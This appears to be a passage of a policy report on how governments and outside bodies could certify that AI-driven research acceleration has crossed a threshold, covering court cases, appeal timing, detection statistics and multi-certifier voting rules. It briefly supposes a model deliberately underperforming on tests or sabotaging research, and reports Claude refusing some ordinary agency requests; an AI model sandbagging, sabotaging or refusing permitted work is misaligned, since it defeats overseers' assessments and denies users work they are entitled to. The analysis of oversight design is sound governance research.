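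The two courts also disagreed about the significance of Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave the refusals little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated them as evidence that Claude might fail the military at a critical moment. A certifying agency could expect similar disagreements over a log showing that research agents had run an experiment unaided, since the log might prove a crossing under one definition but not under another.

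Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was involved. That approach is in tension with *Loper Bright*. If other courts adopt it, a government could get more deference for a research automation finding by presenting it as a security matter.

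Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that courts must distinguish genuine security judgements from pretexts. One way to do so is to check whether the decision came before its justification. Lin noted that Michael's memo appeared one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Seventeen former security officials wrote in October that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A president who declared the threshold crossed on social media and then asked for a report would invite the same challenge, but could avoid it by having a technical body finish and date its assessment first.

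The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work under the statute that the D.C. Circuit considered. Lin's permanent injunction covers the other designation, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that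 case.

### Evidence that the other side cannot see

The government filed its whole record in the California case on the public docket. Lin found that the department's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" if asked. Officials could just as easily misread a developer's usage logs. Showing the developer the evidence before making a finding is a simple way to catch such mistakes.

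American courts usually require the government to show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let the company respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon, some of them in or near a restricted Navy training area. On the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but had no right to the classified evidence. The same court applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a technology company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies".

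A month later the court excused the lack of advance notice in Anthropic's case because of urgency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. Officials could call almost any research automation finding urgent, so this exception could leave developers with little of the protection that *Ralls* gave.

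In *TikTok v. Garland*, the government went further and gave judges classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Congress had passed a law in April 2024 that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law that December, as did the Supreme Court in January 2025. Both courts said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had not considered the secret evidence, because he saw obvious constitutional problems with using it. The case therefore did not settle whether a government could win on secret evidence alone.

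The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter approach in *Commission v. Kadi* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that the authorities must give the person a summary of their reasons and, if he disputes them, prove at least one that is enough to justify the decision. They may withhold evidence from him for good security reasons, but secrecy does not justify withholding it from the court. Kadi won because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations he denied.

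| Case | What the government may withhold | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Ralls* | Classified evidence, from the company | Disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer it |
| *TikTok* | Classified evidence, from the company and the public | Unsettled, because the courts did not rely on that evidence |
| *Kadi* | Sensitive evidence, from the person concerned, if the court accepts the reasons for secrecy | Give a summary of reasons and prove at least one sufficient reason to the court |

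The developer already knows most of the facts about its research automation, because they come from its own records. A government would mainly want to withhold from it intelligence about foreign hackers, information from rival companies, and test questions that it could train its models to answer. The public is far more likely than the developer to be left without evidence, since usage logs and forecasts of future models are trade secrets.

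A lawsuit can make some of this evidence public. Collyer sealed her opinion in MetLife's case and released it about a week later. The watchdog group Better Markets then asked for the sealed briefs and records, and in 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the confidentiality rules in the financial law did not automatically override the public's right to see court records. A developer that wanted to protect its research methods might therefore hesitate to appeal.

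### Zalando and numbers only the company has

Companies can challenge the European Commission's designations of AI models in the EU courts, and a recent case about online platforms suggests how the courts might treat a company with incomplete records. Under the Digital Services Act, the strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023, based on a figure of more than 83 million users. Zalando objected that only customers who saw information from outside sellers should count, and estimated that there were too few of them to meet the threshold.

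In *Zalando v. Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. It held that the Commission was entitled to count all of Zalando's customers because Zalando could not separate those who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not. Zalando said it would appeal.

If a law set a threshold for acceleration caused by AI, a developer could find itself in Zalando's position. If it could not say how much of its faster progress came from AI and how much from new chips, a regulator might attribute all of it to AI. Companies would then have good reason to keep records that distinguish the two. But *Zalando* concerned a head count, and the cause of faster research is much more disputed, so a court might not apply the same reasoning.

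### Making a closed finding credible

A government that cannot publish its evidence has several ways to persuade people that a finding is sound.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | Outsiders with security clearance read everything and say publicly whether they agree | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Published summary with reasons | The agency gives its conclusion, its reasons and as much evidence as it safely can | The agency chooses what to leave out |
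| Special advocate | A lawyer with security clearance challenges the secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot see it | The lawyer usually cannot discuss that evidence with the client |
| Delayed release | The evidence becomes public after a fixed period | It comes too late to affect the finding |

At minimum, outsiders should get a summary, because the other methods give them nothing specific to dispute. For an acceleration finding, the summary could state the estimated pace and its range, the method, and the kinds of evidence withheld. Reviewers with security clearance could then confirm that the summary matches the full record. Britain did something similar in 2016, when a team led by the barrister David Anderson examined secret material on the intelligence agencies' bulk surveillance powers and published its conclusions. Reviewers of an AI finding could do their work within days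 if they already had clearance and knew the company.

Special advocates have represented people in British immigration and national security cases since the late 1990s. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that a hearing with a special advocate is fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A developer would need a special advocate only when evidence came from outside the company, such as from intelligence reports or a rival's records. An advocate for the public might be more useful, because if an agency and a developer both wanted to say that a threshold had not been crossed, nobody else in a closed hearing would argue that it had.

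Delayed release works better for AI than for most secrets because the evidence ages quickly. Anthropic will have much less reason to hide the forecasts it redacted from METR's October assessment once the models in question are on sale. A rule making such material public after six months would also encourage officials to be careful, since they would know outsiders were going to check their work.

### Whether a finding should stand during an appeal

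A company that appeals can ask for a stay, an order that suspends the decision until the court rules. The table measures time from the official decision or, in TikTok's case, from the day the law passed. It also shows how many model generations could arrive in that time, both at the recent interval between Astra releases and at the pace in OpenAI's example of its Critical level.

| Case | Time to the ruling | In force meanwhile? | Generations at ten weeks each | Generations at four weeks each |
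|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zalando* (General Court) | 123 weeks | Yes | 12 | 30 |
| *MetLife* (trial court) | 67 weeks | Yes | 6 | 16 |
| *TikTok* (Supreme Court) | 38 weeks | Not yet due | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic (D.C. Circuit) | 29 weeks | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Anthropic (California) | 25 weeks | Blocked after three weeks | 2 | 6 |

In practice, the decision on a stay could settle the whole dispute. If research had become five times as fast and a court suspended the precautions for 29 weeks, the company would make as much progress before the judges ruled as it used to make in nearly three years (29 × 5 = 145 weeks). If the court refused a stay and the finding turned out to be wrong, the company would have lost 29 weeks to its rivals and would probably get no compensation under American law.

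Judges tend to favour the government when they weigh a company's financial loss against public safety. When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay in April, it described what the company stood to lose as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. European judges have reasoned similarly. Amazon won a suspension of one of its duties under the Digital Services Act in 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled it six months later, partly because the suspension could have delayed achieving the law's aims by years.

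The argument for refusing a stay is strong where the precautions are easy to reverse, since a company that wins its appeal will have lost little. A halt in development needs a different rule, and a law could leave the halt in force during the appeal but set a short deadline for the court and require compensation for the company if the finding proves baseless.

Courts can meet such deadlines. The Supreme Court decided TikTok's case a week after hearing it. In 1952, it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills eight weeks after he ordered it. But judges would have to accept a thinner record and would probably defer even more to the agency on technical facts.

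American courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute no longer matters, so even a fast appeal might be dismissed if a newer model replaced the one in dispute. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon to be decided. A series of findings about successive models would probably qualify.

### Findings that nobody can appeal

All of these appeals came from companies that wanted to escape a finding or a law. If an agency wrongly found that a threshold had not been crossed, the developer would have little reason to appeal, and members of the public would struggle to show the concrete personal injury that American courts require before they can sue. Courts also usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The ordinary rules for reviewing government decisions do not apply to a company's own finding, such as OpenAI's rating of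 GPT-6.2 Sol.

An agency that fears losing in court therefore has a reason to avoid positive findings. By the end of 2018, the financial council had no companies left under designation. MetLife had won its case, and the council had released the other three, including one that had sold off much of its business. The ruling was only part of the cause, but the council had learned that designating a company could mean years of litigation.

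A law could reduce this imbalance by letting someone else sue over a missing finding. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states and environmental groups challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to base its decision on the science and the statute, not on unrelated policy reasons. The agency did not find that the gases endangered the public until December 2009, more than two and a half years after the ruling. A similar right for AI would be of little use unless the law also required a decision within weeks.

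## How recessions and pandemics are declared, and what timing does to an AI finding

How soon anyone can make a finding depends on how soon the evidence arrives. Outside AI, two bodies have long dealt with this problem in opposite ways. A committee of economists usually announces the start of a US recession many months after it began. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, once declared an international health emergency two days after officials confirmed the outbreak.

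### The recession committee

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, first published dates for American recessions in 1929. In 1961 the US Commerce Department began printing them without endorsing them, and the government has no list of its own, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. Since 1978 the NBER's dates have been chosen by a committee of economists appointed by its president. Economists and journalists treat the committee's findings as definitive, so it became a certifier largely by earning people's trust.

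The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A decline's depth can partly make up for its short length. The committee looks at six monthly measures, including employment, incomes and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. Most of the data come from government agencies, and in 2008 the committee published the calculations needed to reproduce its figures.

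On 1 December 2008, the committee announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007, so the recession was already a year old. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) puts the peaks of the measures in different months: payroll employment in December 2007, industrial production in January 2008, and manufacturing and trade sales in June 2008. According to the estimates available at the time, gross domestic product (GDP) rose in the spring of 2008. A popular rule defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Committee member Jeffrey Frankel explained in an article for Harvard's Belfer Center that, under this rule, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half for revised figures. James Poterba, then the NBER's president, told The Harvard Crimson (2008) that the finding did not provide "new information on where the economy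 is at this moment".

The committee made its fastest finding on 8 June 2020, when it dated a peak to February, four months earlier. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that employment and production had fallen so far and so widely that the downturn would count as a recession even if it proved brief. The economy reached its low point in April, so the recession had ended before the committee announced its start. The committee did not announce the April date until July 2021.

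For the six recessions since 1980, the committee took an average of about 7 months to announce a peak and 15 months to announce a low point. It has never changed a date it announced. Frankel (2020) writes that the committee's priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive", and that many others assess the odds of a recession in real time. Waiting also helped the committee avoid a mistake in 2022, when early estimates showed GDP falling for two quarters. It declared no recession, and Frankel reported two years later that revised data had confirmed there was none.

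### Health emergencies

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". An expert committee advises him, but he makes the decision. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. Two of these criteria concern what might happen next, so he can declare an emergency before an outbreak reaches its worst point.

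| Date and disease | Reported cases | The committee's view | Emergency declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2020, new coronavirus | 557 confirmed in China | Divided; advised against | No |
| 30 January 2020, new coronavirus | 7,711 confirmed in China, 83 in 18 other countries | In favour | Yes |
| 23 June 2022, mpox (formerly monkeypox) | 3,040 in 47 countries | 11 against, 3 in favour | No |
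| 23 July 2022, mpox | Over 16,000 in 75 countries | 9 against, 6 in favour | Yes |
| 17 May 2026, Ebola | Over 300 suspected | Had not yet met | Yes |

The committee on the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked it to meet again the next day to study new information from China. The committee already knew that the virus was spreading between people, but several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency, according to WHO (2020), because the choice was "restrictive and binary". They asked for an intermediate level of alert. A week later, confirmed cases in China had grown almost fourteenfold, though more testing may explain some of the growth. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) records that the committee now agreed the outbreak met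 the criteria, and that Tedros declared an emergency.

In July 2022, Tedros declared an mpox emergency without his committee's consensus, apparently the first time this had happened under the current regulations. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. At a press conference, he said he had acted as a "tie-breaker" and admitted that the scientific evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns (WHO, 2022). He ended the emergency in May 2023.

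Some of the nine members' reasons had little to do with whether the outbreak met the criteria. They noted that the disease seemed mild and that cases were levelling off in some countries, but they also worried that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines (WHO, 2022). Similarly, if an AI panel had to decide whether a company's research had doubled in pace, a member who dreaded a halt in development might demand more evidence than she otherwise would. This is another reason to separate the finding from the choice of response.

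In May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before his committee had met, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026) quotes him as acknowledging "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease. By mid-November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, so the alarm was justified, but raising it early did not contain the outbreak. A fast finding is useful only if someone is ready to act on it. The Los Angeles Times also recalls that experts thought a 2024 mpox declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly.

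### Why economists can wait

The recession committee can wait because very little depends on its announcements. Congress passed a stimulus in February 2008 and a bank rescue that October, both before the committee had found that a recession was under way. A premature finding could put a false date into a record that economists use for decades. WHO has less room to wait, because governments may need its declaration to justify spending money and coordinating their response, and cases can multiply while experts wait for better data.

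A finding that AI research has crossed a threshold also triggers precautions, so its certifier has more in common with WHO. But if the threshold requires a "sustained" acceleration, as OpenAI's fivefold test does, the certifier has to wait, like the recession committee, until it can tell a lasting change from a few good months, and that delays the precautions.

### How long it takes to see a doubling

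Suppose an index of AI capabilities has been rising by 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's older trend, and the pace then doubles, adding an extra 1.25 points a month. The company releases a model every two months, and each model's score typically differs from the trend by 3 points of noise, for example because some models happen to suit the benchmarks better than others.

To estimate the new pace, an analyst fits a straight line to the scores. The uncertainty in its slope, known as the standard error, is

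standard error = noise / √(sum of squared deviations of the release dates from their mean)

Four models arriving at months 0, 2, 4 and 6 have a mean arrival time of month 3, and the squared deviations from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) add up to 20. The standard error is 3 points / √20, or 0.67 points a month, so the extra slope of 1.25 is about 1.9 standard errors. With seven models at the same spacing over twelve months, the squared deviations add up to 112, the standard error falls to 0.28, and the extra slope is about 4.4 standard errors.

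| Models | Time since the pace doubled | Extra slope, in standard errors | 95% range around an estimate of 2 times the old pace | Progress during the wait, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 1.9 | 0.9 to 3.1 times | 12 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 2.6 | 1.3 to 2.7 times | 16 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 3.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 times | 20 months |
| 7 | 12 months | 4.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 times | 24 months |

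If the certifier requires the slope to increase by at least 2 standard errors, it has about a 45% chance of detecting the doubling after six months. After a year the chance is about 99%, but by then the company has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

After a year, the certifier can be confident that research has sped up, but not that its pace has doubled, because the true pace could still be only 1.6 times the old one. If the pace has exactly doubled, the estimate will fall below 2 about half the time, however long the certifier waits. A pace 2.5 times the old one would exceed the threshold by only 0.625 points a month, or 2.2 standard errors after a year. A certifier that wants to be nearly certain will therefore find a crossing only when the company is well past the threshold or has been past it for a long time.

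More frequent releases would help only a little. Seven models in six months would raise the figure from 1.9 to 2.2 standard errors, because the dates would still cover the same short period. An assessor with access to internal models would have more scores, but saved versions of the same model tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so they add less information than the same number of separate models would.

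Large accelerations are easier to see, as the collapse of early 2020 was. If progress became five times as fast, three models over four months would show an increase in slope of 4.7 standard errors. But telling a fivefold pace from a fourfold one is as hard as telling a doubled pace from the old one, because the difference in both cases is 1.25 points a month. After six months, the measured pace would be 1.9 standard errors above fourfold, and the company would have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

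These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the old pace, the size of the noise and the date when the pace changed. If the analyst had to estimate the old pace from seven earlier models over a year, the figure for twelve months would fall from 4.4 to 3.1. The calculations also assume that the noise is independent from one model to the next. If several models in a row benefit from the same new training method, a single step up can look like a steeper trend. The slope also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration.

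### Acting before the answer is clear

One remedy is to make a provisional finding and confirm or withdraw it later. Suppose the certifier makes a provisional finding after six months if the extra slope is at least 1 standard error, and a final one after twelve months if it is at least 2. The provisional test would catch a real doubling about 81% of the time, compared with 45% if it required 2 standard errors. It would also raise a false alarm about 16% of the time when nothing had changed, compared with about 2%, and checking again after every release would raise that rate further. As with the rule-out standard, that many false alarms would be acceptable for logging and tighter security, but not for a halt in research.

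WHO followed a similar order with Ebola in 2026. Tedros declared the emergency first, and five days later, after the experts had met, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out recommendations. The January 2020 committee might have acted sooner if it could have chosen an intermediate alert. WHO has since added a "pandemic emergency" to its regulations, but this is a level above the old one, so it does not help a committee that is unsure whether to declare anything.

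Leading indicators can provide earlier warning than the slope. They might include how often agents finish research tasks without help, or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. The certifier should be free to change how much weight it gives them. The recession committee normally pays little attention to unemployment claims, but it used them in 2020 because the monthly employment surveys had missed the collapse in the second half of March. It would likewise be unwise for the certifier to wait for six months of benchmark scores if a company's agents suddenly began running most of its experiments. But these indicators are better suited to starting a provisional finding than to confirming one, because OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold within five months without a comparable rise in the pace of progress.

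A provisional finding also needs an expiry date, or a company could remain under precautions because nobody had reviewed the finding. WHO has reviewed its Ebola recommendations about every three months, following the May set with *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (WHO, 2026) in August and an update in November (WHO, 2026). For AI, the right period depends on how quickly new evidence arrives. If a provisional finding made at six months expired two months later, the certifier would have only one more model and a result of 2.6 standard errors. If it expired after six months, the result would be 4.4 standard errors.

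Establishing that an acceleration has ended may also take longer than establishing that it began. The recession committee has taken about twice as long to identify low points in the economy as peaks. The precautions might stay in place for years if the certifier had to prove that research had slowed before lifting them. A better rule would let the precautions lapse unless the latest estimate still passed the easier, provisional test.

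### What a late finding is good for

A finding that comes a year late cannot protect anyone during that year, but it can help decide who was responsible for any harm. Suppose hackers steal a model's weights in March, and a later investigation dates the crossing to January. If the company's own policy required stronger security after the crossing, the victims could reasonably ask why it was missing. But a court should judge the company by the evidence available in March. In 2008, the best GDP figures the government had showed growth, and it would be unfair to blame someone for relying on them because they were later revised.

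Late findings also let a committee check earlier ones. METR thought that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's threshold, while Anthropic found that they had not. With another year of scores, a committee could estimate when the pace doubled and whether METR or Anthropic had been closer. It could also check leading indicators. If agents' success rates had risen sharply six months before the change in slope, and staff surveys had barely moved, the next certifier would know which to watch. A few such cases would be weak evidence, but there are none yet.

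Finally, a dated crossing can show that a threshold is in the wrong place. If serious incidents began when research was only 1.5 times as fast, a threshold of 2 would be too high. But lowering it to 1.5 might not bring an earlier finding, because the extra slope would be half as large and reach only 2.2 standard errors after a year. The company might do better to keep the old threshold and start its precautions when the leading indicators first move.

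## Requiring two approvals or letting any body declare

A law could have one body make a provisional finding and another confirm it. It could also use a two-key trigger, which requires two bodies to agree, or an any-party trigger, which lets any one of several bodies declare a crossing. Or three bodies could vote. These rules differ in how many crossings they miss, how many false alarms they raise, and how easily one body can block or abuse them.

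### What each rule would catch

Suppose two certifiers each detect 80% of real crossings and raise a false alarm for 10% of models that have not crossed. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

Under a two-key trigger, the pair catches 64% of real crossings (0.8 × 0.8) and raises a false alarm 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), since both bodies have to be wrong. Under an any-party trigger, the pair misses a crossing only when both bodies miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so it catches 96%. It avoids a false alarm only when both bodies avoid one, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the false alarm rate is 19%.

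Three such bodies voting by majority catch a crossing when all three find it (0.8³, or 51.2%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), for a total of about 90%. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 3%.

If one body raises an alert and another confirms it, the confirmed findings are as accurate as under a rule requiring two approvals, because both bodies still have to agree. But the alert comes earlier, and the second body has to work only when the first raises one.

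The last two columns of the table assume a 20% chance of a crossing before anyone looks.

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms | Chance that a declared crossing is real | Chance of a crossing if nobody declares one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Two keys, or an alert and a confirmation | 64% | 1% | 94% | 8% |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 56% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 3% | 89% | 3% |

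With two bodies, the choice between requiring both approvals and letting either declare depends on how much harm a missed crossing does relative to a false alarm. Compared with requiring both, letting either declare catches an extra crossing in 6.4% of cases (0.2 × 0.32) and adds a false alarm in 14.4% (0.8 × 0.18), so it is the better rule if a missed crossing does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm (14.4 / 6.4). A majority of three beats both rules when that ratio is between about 0.3 and 10, but it requires a third qualified body, and there are few experts to staff one.

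The bodies also have to apply the same threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a simulated cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy did not require any action because it had no threshold for cyber skills. The paper proposes a common minimum threshold that both models would have crossed. Similarly, OpenAI's four embedded assessors do not count as four votes on its self-improvement rating, because none of them is checking that rating.

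### When the bodies share their evidence

Certifiers are unlikely to be fully independent. If two of them rely on the same figures from a developer, a wrong figure misleads both. If both use saturated tests, or a model deliberately underperforms, they are likely to miss the same crossing. If they always reach the same answer, every rule performs the same as a single body. The middle column assumes that half the time the bodies share their evidence and reach the same answer, and the rest of the time they judge independently.

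| Rule | Fully independent | Same answer half the time | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 64% caught, 1% false alarms | 72%, 5.5% | 80%, 10% |
| Either of two | 96%, 19% | 88%, 14.5% | 80%, 10% |
| Majority of three | 90%, 3% | 85%, 6% | 80%, 10% |

If the certifiers' errors were fully dependent, a hundred certifiers would miss the same 20% of crossings as one. Adding certifiers might even do harm, because the public would find a hundred matching verdicts much more reassuring than one.

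METR's June judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, so it was not fully independent of OpenAI's own finding. Certifying bodies could also make the same mistakes if they use the same AI model to read a company's logs. The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI agents to read logs and admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones noted.

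A better design would give each body different evidence. One could estimate the pace of progress from benchmark scores, another could study usage logs and interview staff, and a third could run its own training experiments. Some evidence could come from sources other than the developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for parties that do not trust each other, would verify limits on training by tracking AI chips. A certifier could use similar records to check whether more computing power explained a company's faster progress. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are also a rough guide to how independent an auditor's evidence is.

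Independent bodies will disagree more often. Under the original assumptions, two of them would disagree on 32% of real crossings and 18% of models that had not crossed. Some disagreement therefore suggests that the second body is adding information.

### How false alarms add up

Certifiers would have to assess every major release, which gives them many chances to be wrong. A company with one release every ten weeks has about five a year. If none of them crosses the threshold, and each body independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm on each release, the chance of at least one false declaration during the year is about 65% when either of two bodies can declare a crossing (1 − 0.81⁵). It is 41% with one body, 13% when two of three bodies must agree, and 5% when two bodies must both agree.

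The same arithmetic can help auditors find real failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers about work AI did for them, to check that someone at the company understands it. If 10% of such work would fail an audit, 7 random audits have about a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, and 22 have a 90% chance. An any-party trigger with a 10% false alarm rate per assessment would have the same chances of producing at least one false alarm after 7 and 22 assessments, even if no model ever crossed the threshold.

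Repeating the assessment makes a two-key trigger look better, because the bodies may catch a crossing in the next release that they missed in this one. If each round misses 36% of crossings, two independent rounds would catch 87% (1 − 0.36²), but the second round would come ten weeks later. If both rounds used the same saturated test, the second would catch very few additional crossings.

### Blocking a finding, or forcing one

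These figures assume that each body reports what it believes. Suppose instead that one body dislikes the consequences and stays silent about half the crossings it finds, or that it wants attention or to hurt a rival and raises false alarms about half the models that have not crossed. In both cases, the other bodies remain honest and independent.

| Rule | Crossings caught when one body stays silent half the time | False alarms when one body raises them half the time |
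|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 32% | 5% |
| Either of two | 88% | 55% |
| Majority of three | 77% | 10% |

A reluctant body therefore does the most damage when two approvals are required, and a reckless one does the most when any body can declare. If OpenAI were one of two bodies that had to approve a Critical finding on self-improvement, it could prevent the halt by doing nothing. A president who opposed any slowdown could do the same through an agency he controlled. If any body could declare, a competitor's engineers or an ambitious regulator could stop a company's work with weak evidence. Requiring two of three bodies to agree limits both problems, provided that no one appoints two of the three.

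A single government body can also misuse the power to block. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company can't easily tell whether such a decision is about safety. A rule that lets any one body declare a crossing would need a short, fixed list of eligible bodies, and each should have to publish its reasons and the threshold it applied.

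### Mild precautions after one finding, a halt after two

A law could set different rules for different precautions. It could require logging, tighter security and outside monitoring when either of two bodies finds a crossing, and a halt in development only when both do. Of 100 real crossings, 64 would lead to a halt, 32 to only the milder precautions and 4 to no action. Of 100 models that had not crossed, 1 would face a halt, 18 only the milder precautions and 81 no action.

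This also reduces the damage a dishonest body can do. A reluctant developer could still block the halt, but it could not avoid the logging. A rival that raised a false alarm would gain little, because the other company could keep working. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that a government-led project be required to report capabilities well below those that would trigger a pause.

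The main weakness is that 32 real crossings would not lead to a halt. Logging might not be enough if a model had taken over most of a company's research. The second body should therefore have to reconsider when new evidence arrives. The law could also require a halt on a single finding in an extreme case, such as clear signs that a model had sabotaged the research.

### Where the earlier cases fit

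| Case | Arrangement | Who can prevent a finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic rating their own models | One body alone, with advice from reviewers | The developer |
| Recession dates | One body alone | The committee |
| International health emergencies | One body alone, with advice from experts | WHO's Director-General |
| OpenAI's AGI panel | A declaration by OpenAI, then confirmation by experts | OpenAI or the panel |
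| EU scientific panel | An alert, then a decision by the Commission, which can also act without one | The Commission |
| US financial stability council | A two-thirds vote that has to include the Treasury secretary | The secretary, or enough other members |
| State lawsuits over a developer's framework | Similar to an any-party trigger, since New York and Illinois can each sue | No single state |

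The state lawsuits are the closest example of an any-party trigger, but a lawsuit is only an accusation until a court agrees with it.

The second approval in OpenAI's AGI contract guarded against a premature claim of AGI. With research automation, a developer facing a halt is more likely to deny that it has crossed the threshold, so the denial needs confirmation. A law could require an outside body to agree before a developer treats a model as below the threshold. This works like letting either body declare a crossing, because either can stop the model by refusing to clear it.

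A developer's admission that it has crossed a threshold could take effect without a second body's approval, at least for the milder precautions, because few companies would accept a costly restriction just for the publicity.

### Published designs for AI

Few published proposals for AI explain how to combine several certifiers' verdicts. Most divide the work between bodies instead of having two of them answer the same question.

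Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), developers would share their measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements using CAISI's methods, and CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether more safeguards were needed. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend precautions. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

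Three kinds of body would therefore be involved, but a mistake in the developer's measurements could mislead all of them. The plan also leaves open who would declare that a threshold had been crossed. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the plan much less specific about measurement methods, thresholds and assessors than about overriding state laws.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give the government more power. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test models for several dangers, including automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This would separate testing from decision-making, but an agency that wanted to avoid a slowdown could still ignore a bad result.

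On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The wait would not depend on anyone finding that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said a legal requirement would need some means of verification, Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports. Critics quoted by Common Dreams consider the plan too weak, and Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

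In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come closer to proposing a system with several certifiers. In the most ambitious of their four options, several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government could require that risk to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They consider this the best option if done well, but admit that relying on subjective estimates would make it more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

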